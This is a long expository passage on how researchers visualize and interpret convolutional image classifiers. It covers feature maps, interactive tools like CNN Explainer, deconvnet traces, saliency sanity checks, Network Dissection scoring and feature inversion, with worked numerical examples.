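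A filter in the second layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 weights at each position, and a single color can't show 96 values. A program can draw each channel's slice of the filter as a separate gray tile. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) includes a picture of second-layer weights in the style of the first layer's. Drawing every filter in Zeiler and Fergus's second layer would take 256 × 96 = 24,576 tiles. A bigger problem than the number of tiles is that each one shows how the filter weights one feature map, which means little to someone who doesn't know what that map responds to. The corner filter from the worked example would appear as two identical white squares, which don't suggest a corner.

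Feature maps don't have this problem, since at any depth each one is a flat grid with one number per position. But a feature map is computed from a particular image, so it shows only how the filter responded to that image.

### From browser demos to live video

*ActiVis* (2017) describes drawing each layer's filters or activations as a common approach to interpreting deep networks. Karpathy's *ConvNetJS CIFAR-10 demo*, an early example that anyone could run, is a web page that trains a small network on 32×32 photographs in the browser. During training, a panel shows the activations of every layer in order, with the largest and smallest values printed beside them. Imperial College London's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)* is a slower version for handwritten digits. The user starts with random weights and moves forward one epoch (a full pass through the training images) at a time, watching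 the feature maps change while their grids stay the same size.

In *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Harley (2015) objected that Karpathy's page lists the layers without showing how they connect, and that users can't supply their own images. Harley's display is a three-dimensional diagram of a digit classifier, with a colored node for every activation. The user draws a digit and the nodes change color immediately. Pointing at a node shows the lines leading into it, and clicking on it shows its inputs, weights and calculation.

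Harley shows the lines only on request because there are so many. The input is 32×32, so each of the six 5×5 filters in the first layer fits at 28×28 positions. That makes 4,704 nodes with 25 incoming lines each, or 117,600 lines for one layer. Viewing the lines one node at a time makes it obvious that a convolutional node takes input from a small patch, while a fully connected node takes input from the whole layer below. Harley also suggests gradually turning a 1 into a 2 to watch the activation for "1" fall as the one for "2" rises.

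*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which shows the activations of a network nearly identical to AlexNet as it processes live webcam video. The toolbox draws layer 5 as 256 gray tiles of 13×13 pixels, arranged 16 by 16. Position inside a tile corresponds to position in the camera picture, but the order of the tiles is arbitrary. Even the first layer, which has the most activations, fits into a square 550 pixels wide, so a user can see everything that passes from one layer to the next.

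Video lets the user change the input and watch the response. Channel 151 of layer 5 responded to faces even when their size, pose or lighting changed. It also responded to a cat's face and lions' faces. ImageNet has no "face" class, so training produced this detector without a label for it. Video is better evidence here than a single still because each movement tests what the response depends on.

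The webcam also revealed an instability that still photographs had hidden. When none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was in view, Yosinski and colleagues expected steady, low probabilities, but the output fluctuated, often in response to camera noise alone. Layers 6 and 7 were similarly sensitive, while layer 5 and those below it were steadier.

Later tools showed similar pictures in new settings. In *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality*, Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues (2019) placed the network in a virtual room, with each layer shown as a box sized in proportion to its output. When a layer is selected, its filters and gray feature maps appear on the wall behind.

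### One image through CNN Explainer

Wang and colleagues designed CNN Explainer to connect a network's overall structure with the arithmetic inside it, which earlier tools tended to show separately. It runs in a browser. Within six months of its release in May 2020, it had about 300 visitors a day, according to Georgia Tech's *Why is This New Deep Learning Visualization Going Viral?*.

The tool displays the small network whose receptive fields appear in the table above. The network's ten classes, taken from the Tiny ImageNet collection of 64×64 photographs, are lifeboat, ladybug, pizza, bell pepper, school bus, koala, espresso, red panda, orange and sports car. It correctly labels 70.8% of photographs it was not trained on, compared with 10% for random guessing. Each layer has only ten channels, so the tool can draw them all.

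The overview, which opens first, shows each layer as a column of heatmaps, from the photograph on the left to the ten classes on the right. Blue stands for positive numbers, red for negative ones and white for zero. Pointing at a map shows which maps in the previous column feed it.

For a photograph of a red bell pepper, the first column contains three 64×64 maps for red, green and blue, and the red one has high values over the pepper. The second column contains ten 62×62 maps, each a different weighted mix of the three colors over 3×3 patches. Neighboring entries describe patches only one pixel apart, so outlines in the photograph can still appear as outlines in the maps. In the third column, ReLU has turned every red (negative) area white and left the blue (positive) areas unchanged, as Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) note in *CNN 101*, their account of an earlier prototype. From here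 on, a viewer can't tell whether a negative total was just below zero or far below it.

The second convolution and its ReLU give ten 60×60 maps. Pooling reduces them to 30×30, which makes the outlines visibly blocky. The second set of layers takes the grid down to 13×13, so each of the last ten maps has only 169 squares. A viewer can see, for example, that a channel is active toward the upper left, but would struggle to recognize a pepper in any of these maps. The network has gone from 12,288 numbers in the photograph to 38,440 after the first convolution and 1,690 at this point.

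Clicking on a map in a convolutional layer opens an animated view of how the network computed it. For a map in the second convolution, the tool shows the ten maps that feed it and slides a separate 3×3 slice of the filter across each one. This gives ten intermediate maps, which the layer adds together along with the bias. The intermediate maps, which most diagrams leave out, contain information that the finished map lacks. If one has 5 at some position and another has −5, the two cancel, so the finished map can be white where two of the channels below responded strongly.

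A further click opens the formula view, which shows the nine multiplications at the position under the pointer with the actual pixel values and weights. Similar views cover ReLU, pooling and softmax. The displayed filters are always 3×3 with a stride of 1 and no padding, but a separate widget lets users change these settings and see which filter sizes and strides don't fit a given input.

Clicking on a class instead of a map shows how the network gets from the 13×13 maps to a label. The tool unrolls the ten maps row by row into a list of 1,690 numbers, drawn as short colored lines, and connects each of them to the class. The score of class *k* is

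$$s_k=b_k+\sum_{c=1}^{10}\sum_{i=1}^{13}\sum_{j=1}^{13} w_k(i,j,c)\,x(i,j,c)$$

where *x*(*i*, *j*, *c*) is the activation in row *i* and column *j* of map *c*, and *w* and *b* are learned weights and a bias. Softmax then converts the ten scores into probabilities.

Each class has its own weight for every square of every map, so a response in the upper left can count toward "lifeboat" while the same response in the lower right counts against it. The label therefore depends on these weights as well as on the ten final maps. This last step has 16,910 weights and biases, compared with 3,010 in the four convolutional layers combined.

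One user uploaded a photograph of a pizza topped with bell pepper. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to *e* raised to the difference of their scores, so the scores were only ln(0.71/0.2) ≈ 1.27 apart. The user guessed that "ladybug" came from a red dot in the picture. That may be right, but looking at the maps can't confirm it. A better test would be to cover the dot and run the picture again, which the tool allows because it accepts any image. The network labeled another user's photograph of himself "espresso". It has no "none of these" option, so every picture gets one of the ten labels.

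CNN Explainer leaves out training because Wang and colleagues judged that explaining backpropagation would need a different design. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) covers training, but for small fully connected networks that learn from tables of numbers. It shows green pulses moving forward through the network as it computes its output, then red pulses carrying the error signal backward, and each weight changes when the red pulse arrives. Transformer Explainer (2024) and the similar LLM Visualization follow text through a transformer. Of the seven tools Sharma and Rawassizadeh compare, only CNN Explainer is specifically for convolutional networks.

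### How display choices change the picture

Every heatmap requires a rule for turning activations into colors. A common one rescales each map separately, so that its lowest value becomes 0 (black) and its highest becomes 1 (white). Here are four rows from four different feature maps, the last taken before ReLU:

```
feature map               after rescaling

0    0.02   0.02   0      0  1  1  0
0    20     20     0      0  1  1  0
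3    0      0      3      1  0  0  1
0   -3     -3      0      1  0  0  1
```

The first two look the same after rescaling, though one response is a thousand times stronger. The last two also look the same, though one contains two separate responses and the other contains none, only a strong negative total where the image has the opposite kind of edge. CNN Explainer's colors would distinguish the last two, since zero is always white.

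Putting all the maps on one scale only partly solves the problem, because weak maps can disappear. On a scale from 0 to 20 with 256 shades of gray, a value of 0.02 rounds to black. A weak map could still matter, because the next layer multiplies its values by weights. A value of 0.02 with a weight of 50 contributes as much as a value of 20 with a weight of 0.05.

The size of a channel's activations is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a filter's weights and bias by 1,000 and divide the next layer's weights on that channel by 1,000, the channel's maximum might go from 0.02 to 20, but every later number in the network stays the same because ReLU and max pooling preserve the factor. The relative brightness of two channels is therefore a poor guide to their importance unless one also knows the weights that follow. Comparing one channel across several images is safer. A display could support this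 by giving each channel a fixed range based on its activations for many images.

Printing the range next to the picture also helps. Virtual Labs, a teaching site, lists the minimum, maximum and mean of each channel of its transformed input image. Karpathy's panel does something similar for every layer. In a copy of the panel's text on a Chinese programming blog, *ConvNetJS CIFAR-10 demo 卷积神经网络分类demo*, the ten class probabilities run from 0.064 to 0.173, so the network only mildly favored some classes over others. If those values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the most likely class would be pure white and the least likely pure black, which would make the network look much more confident than it was.

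CNN Explainer lets the user choose which group of layers shares a color range. A narrow group shows differences between neighboring layers more clearly, while a wide one makes distant layers comparable but may leave some of them almost white.

Enlarging a feature map can also mislead. To lay a 13×13 map over a 224×224-pixel photograph, a program has to stretch each activation over about 17×17 pixels. If it blends neighboring values smoothly, the result has curved contours that seem to follow the object, although the network computed nothing that fine. The part of the photograph that caused a bright area can also be much larger than the bright area itself. In layer 5 of Zeiler and Fergus's network, neighboring activations are 16 pixels apart, but each can depend on a patch 139 pixels wide.

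### Naming a channel's role by eye

All of these choices come up in a plant-disease classifier from April 2026. In *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C*, Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with eight convolutional layers to sort leaf photographs into 38 classes, such as "apple black rot" and "healthy grape". It classified 99.53% of the validation images correctly. To examine how it works, they ran one test image through it and drew a row of 16 feature maps for each convolutional layer.

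Based on these rows, they describe layers 1 and 2 as detectors of edges and color gradients, and layers 3 and 4 as detectors of texture and lesion boundaries. In layers 5 to 8 they see sparse activations that correspond to diseased regions. They call this qualitative evidence that the network has learned a meaningful hierarchy of plant pathology.

The layers have 32, 32, 64, 64, 128, 128, 256 and 256 channels, 960 in all. The picture shows the first 16 from each layer, 128 in total. That is half the channels in each of the first two layers but only a sixteenth in each of the last two, where the most interesting claim applies. Taking the first 16 avoids choosing the most attractive channels, but the sample is small. If 13 of the 256 channels in a layer responded to some feature, a set of 16 would miss all of them about four times in ten.

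Sherifi and colleagues rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 1, but don't say whether they rescaled each map separately or a whole layer together. The choice affects what "sparse" means. If they rescaled each map separately, even a channel that barely responded to the leaf has a fully bright spot somewhere. If they rescaled whole layers, a few strong channels could make the others look almost empty.

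Each of these 128 maps shows where its channel responded to this leaf, and where that response was stronger or weaker. Some of the deep maps are bright over the diseased patches and dark elsewhere. A channel that detects disease would produce such a map, but so would one that responds to anything brown, or to any dark spot on a green background, because on this leaf all of these features are in the same place. Telling these possibilities apart would require other pictures, such as a healthy leaf with a brown smudge of soil. The network's high accuracy isn't enough to tell them apart either, because a network could reach it using brownness if the brown areas in its photographs are nearly always disease.

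In Yosinski and colleagues' network, for example, channel 2 of layer 5 responded most strongly to dog faces, but in one webcam scene it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Anyone who had seen only the channel's map for a picture of a dog would have called it a dog-face detector.

The plant-disease study also used Grad-CAM, which weights each of the last convolutional layer's maps by how strongly the chosen class's score depends on it, then adds the maps together. The result takes some account of what the later layers do with the maps. In four correctly classified photographs, the heatmap was warmest over the visible lesions, which Sherifi and colleagues take as confirmation that the classifier relies on relevant features. They produced each heatmap by smoothly enlarging a 28×28 grid to 224×224 pixels. By the recursion for receptive fields, each value in the original grid can depend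 on a patch 68 pixels wide. A warm spot over a lesion could therefore reflect a response to the lesion, the healthy tissue around it or the contrast between them.

An ordinary feature map doesn't show how much its channel affects the label. A channel can respond strongly to an image and still have almost no effect on the label if the next layer's weights on it are close to zero. In CNN Explainer, a user can look at those weights for the last ten maps because these maps connect directly to the classes. An earlier map affects the label through several more layers, each with its own ReLU.

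Looking at one map at a time can also miss what several channels encode together. Yosinski and colleagues point out that a unit's contribution depends on the other units in its layer, which is one reason to study the units together. In the worked example with the bright block, the corner stands out only in the sum of the two edge maps, because it is not the brightest point in either one.

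## Real images that excite a unit, and tracing its activity back to pixels

To learn what a unit responds to in general, researchers usually run many photographs through the network, record the unit's activations, and keep the image crops that produced the highest ones. These crops are called the unit's dataset examples.

For a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5 of their classifier, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each with the patch of photograph that caused it. They preferred this to computing the one image that excites a unit most, because a single image doesn't show how much the input can vary before the response fades, while nine crops of, for example, dogs in different poses give some indication.

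However, the nine strongest activations are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. A layer 5 channel has 13 × 13 = 169 activations per photograph, or 8.45 million for the whole collection, so the top nine are about one in a million. Suppose a unit reaches 10 for dog faces and 6 for flowers. All nine crops may show dogs, but the next layer multiplies the 6s by the same weights as the 10s. If flowers are more common than dog faces, they may account for most of the next layer's input from this unit. Yosinski and colleagues' channel for dog faces and printed flowers may be an example.

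Dataset examples also depend on the collection, since a collection without keyboards can't reveal a keyboard detector. Each crop contains everything in the receptive field, so if all nine crops show a dog on a lawn, the unit might respond to the dog, the lawn or the dog's outline against the grass.

### Running the network backward from one activation

To find out which part of a crop mattered, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler and others had proposed deconvnets in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels, but this one learns nothing and reuses the classifier's own filters in reverse. It works as follows:

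1. Run the image through the classifier. At each pooling layer, record which position in each window held the maximum. These records are called switches.
2. Pick one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below, and overlapping copies add up.
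6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

The corner filter from the first worked example is simple enough to trace by hand. It had one nonzero activation, a 1 in the third row and third column, and a weight of 1 on each of the two edge maps. There is no pooling to undo, so the 1 goes back into the same position in both maps, and each map then adds a copy of its own filter to the image:

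```
vertical     horizontal     trace

-1  0  1     -1 -1 -1       -2 -1  0
-1  0  1      0  0  0       -1  0  1
-1  0  1      1  1  1        0  1  2
```

The trace is dark at the upper left and bright at the lower right, roughly like the corner of the bright block. It is clearly better than a drawing of the corner filter's weights.

The switches matter when there is pooling. The rows 0 3 3 0 and 3 0 0 3 give the same pooled output, but unpooling can use the switches to restore each row correctly.

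The corner example also shows two limitations. First, nothing in the trace came from the image, so any image that gave the corner filter a 1 at that position would have the same trace. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) notes more generally that a deconvnet gets information about the particular image almost entirely from the switches, so without pooling it shows an average pattern. Second, if the corner filter had a weight of −1 on a third channel, the backward signal to that channel would be negative and the rectification in step 4 would erase it. A trace therefore shows what counted toward an activation at each stage, but can leave out what would have counted against it.

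### What the traces looked like in layers 2 to 5

Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and other combinations of edges and colors in layer 2. Layer 3 had more complex patterns, such as meshes and text, which they described as similar textures. Layer 4 varied a lot and was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs. They saw whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses in layer 5.

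The now-standard account, in which a network detects edges, then textures, then parts, then objects, closely follows the description Zeiler and Fergus first posted in November 2013. The general idea goes back at least to Fukushima, but their pictures seemed to show it happening in a network that had learned from ordinary photographs.

One layer 5 channel became a standard example of why tracing is useful. Its nine patches appeared to have little in common because the foreground objects were all different, but the traces showed the grass in the background. The channel also fits poorly with the standard account that later layers respond to objects, since it is in the last convolutional layer and grass is closer to a texture than to an object.

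Zeiler and Fergus also traced each channel's strongest activation back to pixels at eight points in training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

Part of the progression follows from the architecture, since layer 2's receptive fields are too small for a whole keyboard in close-up. The rest depends on someone's judgment of what nine pictures have in common. The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualization, because the people who judge the pictures usually invented the method.

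### Fixing AlexNet's first two layers

The pictures also helped improve the network's design, without anyone having to name what a unit detects. When Zeiler and Fergus drew AlexNet's first-layer filters, they found very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The traces from layer 2 showed aliasing artifacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. They replaced the 11×11 filters with 7×7 ones and reduced the stride to 2, and the pictures of both layers became cleaner.

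The new model's top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label isn't among the network's five best guesses, was 16.5% on the validation images, compared with 18.2% for AlexNet. The new model also had a stride of 2 in its second layer, and its layers 3 to 5 had connections that AlexNet left out because it was split between two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the repair.

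### Covering parts of the photograph

As a check on the traces, Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across a photograph and ran the classifier again at each position. They recorded the total activity of one layer 5 channel, the one with the strongest response to the uncovered photograph, along with the probability of the correct class and the most likely label. Drawn as heatmaps, these are occlusion maps. They published three examples:

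| Photograph | Strongest layer 5 channel | What the classifier needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a tennis ball | The dog's face | The dog's face; with it covered, the label became "tennis ball" |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound among people | The people's faces | The dog |

Covering the region that appeared in the trace reduced the channel's activity, and they took this as validation of the other traces. The test shows that the channel responded to something in that region, but it can't confirm the fine detail of a trace, because a rough outline of the same region would have passed too.

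In the second and third photographs, the strongest channel responded to something the classifier barely needed, so a picture of the most active unit can be a bad guide to why the network assigned a label.

Some of the effect may also come from the gray square itself, which is unusual in a photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies ways to explain individual predictions, lists occlusion among the methods that can give implausible explanations because they feed the network unrealistic images.

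### Whether a trace depends on the unit

If a trace describes a unit, choosing another unit should change the trace. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet. They passed a photograph of a house through the network once, kept the switches, and started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, or a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layers.

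They concluded that the switches determine most of the picture, which makes the traces in a grid of dataset examples hard to interpret. Each photograph is in the grid because it strongly excites the unit, so we can learn something about the unit from the photographs alone. The traces then add the outlines of things in those photographs.

The problem is related to the way a deconvnet handles ReLU. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, connected deconvnets with the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. As Mahendran and Vedaldi showed, the two backward passes differ only at the ReLUs. The gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU if the unit was active in the forward pass. A deconvnet passes it if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced,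 requires both. For four units:

```
input to ReLU, forward       2   -1    3   -2
signal arriving, backward    5    4   -6   -1

gradient                     5    0   -6    0
deconvnet                    5    4    0    0
guided backpropagation       5    0    0    0
```

Zeiler and Fergus report in a footnote that using the gradient's rule instead of their own gave much less clear pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the pictures made with Zeiler and Fergus's rule are clearer because they copy the image.

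Their argument starts with random filters. A filter is active on an image patch only if it matches the patch at least slightly. Each active filter is mostly noise, but because they all partly match the patch, the noise cancels in a sum of many active filters and the patch remains. Guided backpropagation computes such a sum, because it uses only active filters and gives them only positive weights. The gradient uses the same filters with both positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels too. A deconvnet without pooling also gives noise, since it includes filters that were inactive. Max pooling changes this because the maximum in a window is usually at a position where the filter was active, so the switches mostly exclude inactive filters, as the gradient's rule does.

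The experiments supported this. In a VGG-16 with random weights, which can't recognize anything, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail. In a trained VGG-16 they reproduced only parts of it, mostly the same parts for every class. Nie and colleagues compared each method's pictures for two random classes on 10,000 photographs, and the gradient's pictures differed far more than those of the other two methods. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient picture changed a lot and the other two hardly changed.

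Training still has some influence on the picture. As Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into more of the convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Using trained weights in the fully connected layers too made almost no difference. So the picture does reflect which patches get through the trained filters. But these experiments varied the class, while Zeiler and Fergus traced units in the middle of the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment is closer to what Zeiler and Fergus did, and its results agree with those of Nie and colleagues.

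### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A saliency map is a picture the size of the input that is supposed to show how much each pixel matters to the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any method for making these maps should pass if its maps are to explain a particular network.

In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. That network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used several networks, including Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller ones on digits and pictures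 of clothing.

They did not test the original deconvnet. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the weight test on it and on several related methods. The results of the weight test were:

| Method | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained | Adebayo and colleagues |
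| Guided backpropagation; Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Deconvnet | Failed | Sixt and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | Passed | Sixt and colleagues |

The methods in the third row multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the image itself. The image's outline remains visible even when the gradient is random, so the maps still look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to those of guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees a bird's edges highlighted may take them as the reason for the label "bird" when they are only the edges in the photograph.

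Several groups have since criticized the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the photographs. If an image contains a single centered object, a correct map for the trained network highlights that object, and a map for a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both pictures in the random one. The gradient did equally well. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the weights, which is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained filters determine which patches survive.

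Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is about zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly, so the measure favors noisy maps such as those from gradients. They also argue that maps made before and after the upper layers are randomized should be somewhat similar. If the untouched lower layers ignore the smooth surface of a lake, randomizing the layers above cannot make the lake affect the output. In a test that replaced patches of the photograph with blurred copies, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the gradient did.

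A more recent theory may explain how one method can do badly on one test and well on the other. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that guided backpropagation and three similar methods show what information from the image the network uses, and that people misread this as a score for each pixel. According to their theory, the maps survive randomization because random filters still respond to the image, but should degrade if most of the weights are deleted, and they did. They also used the method to see where a trained VGG-16 loses information. In their pictures of a bird, color disappeared in the lower layers, and the leaves and branches behind the bird disappeared in the higher ones.

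Researchers still use the weight test, with varying confidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports an average overlap of only 0.042 between its maps for trained and random networks on 100 photographs, and cites this as evidence that the maps are more than edge detection. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also runs the test, but only as a "complementary diagnostic tool" because of Binder and colleagues' objections.

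None of this affects the dataset examples, which involve no backward pass. The dog faces and keyboards in Zeiler and Fergus's grids are visible in the photographs. The interpretation of the grass channel is more doubtful because it came from the traces. A trace from a different layer 5 channel on the same nine patches might also have shown grass. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network, and their own deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones, so their result may not fully apply to the original network. Covering the grass in those photographs, and then the objects, would test the interpretation more directly.

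### Scoring units against labeled images

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the viewer's judgment with a score. They combined several image collections in which people had outlined and named things, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 468 scenes. A program labeled every pixel with one of 11 color names. They then evaluated each unit as a tool for outlining one of these things.

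For each unit *k*, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, over all images and positions. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. The score for a label *c* is the overlap between the marked area *M* and the labeled area *L*, divided by the area that either one covers, with both totals taken over the whole collection:

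$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

If a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, the "dog" areas cover 2,000, and the two overlap on 500, the score is 500/2,500 = 0.2. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring label if that score is above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues say that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

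Using the top 0.5% of a unit's activations is much better than using the top nine, but it still ignores the other 99.5%. It also limits the scores for common labels. A unit is marked on about 0.5% of the total area, so if gray covers an eighth or more of the pixels, the unit's score for "gray" can't exceed 0.04, even if all of the marked area is gray.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, using an AlexNet that had learned to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The raters looked at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The second column below gives the share of units for which raters accepted a description that a person had written in an earlier study. The other two columns cover only those units:

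| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Second group accepted the human description | Raters accepted the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst in layer 1. Bau and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable labels for simple patterns. The collection has no category for edges or corners.

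Bau and colleagues also asked whether it makes sense to interpret single units. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units is just as interpretable as one unit. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of layer 5, which turned each channel into a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer can undo it, but the number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%. So the individual channels are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them, and naming them is not arbitrary.

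### How well the evidence supports edges, textures, parts and objects

Bau and colleagues scored all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet's objects. Detectors for colors and textures dominated layers 1 and 2, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in layer 5. This pattern agrees with Zeiler and Fergus's description, and the evidence is stronger because a fixed rule assigned the labels to every channel.

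This evidence supports a gradual shift in the mix of units from layer to layer rather than distinct stages. It can't confirm that edges come first, because the labels don't include edges, though the drawings of first-layer filters show them directly. Whether a unit counts as a texture or an object detector also depends on the labeler. Human annotators labeled one layer 4 unit a "windows" detector, while the program labeled it a "chequered" texture. The annotators labeled another unit "horizontal lines", and the program labeled it "crosswalk".

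A high score for an object doesn't prove that the unit detects the object. Most of the area inside a dog's outline is fur, so a unit that responds to fur could score well for "dog". Telling a dog detector from a fur detector requires images in which shape and texture don't match. Testing whether the network uses the detector is a separate step, which requires removing the unit.

Bau and colleagues scored layer 5 at successive points in training and found that object and part detectors emerged after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. They saw no sign that these units had first detected textures, so the order in which features appear across layers is not the order in which units learn them.

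How far the progression goes also depends on the training task. Networks trained without human labels, for example by putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, had many texture detectors in their last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to color black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, because its input images had no color.

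## What can be recovered from one layer: the image and the class

Dataset examples and traces describe one unit at a time, but the next layer takes its input from all the units together. Feature inversion also uses the whole layer, and tries to reconstruct a photograph from all the activations it produces there, here called the photograph's code. It is hard to tell which details of the reconstruction come from the code and which come from the method.

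A tiny example shows the options. Suppose an image is a row of four numbers, either 0 3 3 0 or 3 0 0 3 with equal probability, and the layer is max pooling over pairs. Both rows have the code 3 3. Someone who knows only the code could do any of the following:

```
                                reconstruction       its code

search for a smooth match       3    3    3    3     3    3
average the possible images     1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5   1.5  1.5
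draw one possible image         0    3    3    0     3    3
```

The search finds a row that matches the code exactly but never occurs as an image. The average has the lowest expected squared error of any guess, but its code is wrong. The draw is a real image with the right code, but half the time it is not the original. Researchers have tried all three on real networks.

### Searching for a matching image

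Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust its pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2+\lambda R(x)$$

Φ₀ is the photograph's code, and Φ(*x*) is the code of the candidate image *x*. The first term is the squared distance between the two codes. In practice, this is divided by the squared length of Φ₀ to make layers with large and small activations comparable. Backpropagation computes how each pixel affects the distance, as it does for weights in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

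The second term penalizes images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets how much this matters. *R* has two parts. One adds up the sixth power of every pixel's distance from the average color, which keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Bigl[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Bigr]$$

Squaring favors gradual changes. Going from 0 to 3 in one step gives a penalty of 9, while three steps of 1 give a total of only 3. Without squaring, both penalties would be 3. Reconstructions made without squaring had isolated spikes at the positions that subsampling keeps. Squaring removed the spikes but also blurred the edges.

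The search uses nothing from the photograph except its code, whereas a deconvnet also needs the pooling switches.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from the output of each layer of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the first few layers were nearly identical to the originals. The photographs remained recognizable through all the convolutional layers, but grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were collages of parts that resembled those in the photograph but were arranged differently. Reconstructions of a flamingo picture from the last layers showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Some elements of the original were still identifiable in reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores.

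Some of the growing fuzziness comes from the method, which uses a stronger smoothness penalty for deeper layers. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.5 in the early layers, 5 in the middle and 50 from the fifth convolution onward, values chosen partly because the results looked better. At the last layer, the reconstruction's code differed from the original's by an average of 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' codes. With the weakest penalty the difference was 5.3%, but reconstructions made with a much weaker penalty barely resembled natural images. So images that people can't recognize can match the network's class scores at least as well as recognizable ones.

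To test whether a mismatch of 10% or 20% is small enough for the pictures to be meaningful, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the reconstructions back through the network in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016). With a suitable penalty, in most cases more than 80% of the reconstructions got the same label as the original photographs. The researchers also ran the search from 24 random starting points for each of 24 photographs. Except with the strongest penalty, all the starts led to about equally good matches, so the differences between the results mostly reflect image details that the code doesn't determine, rather than failed searches.

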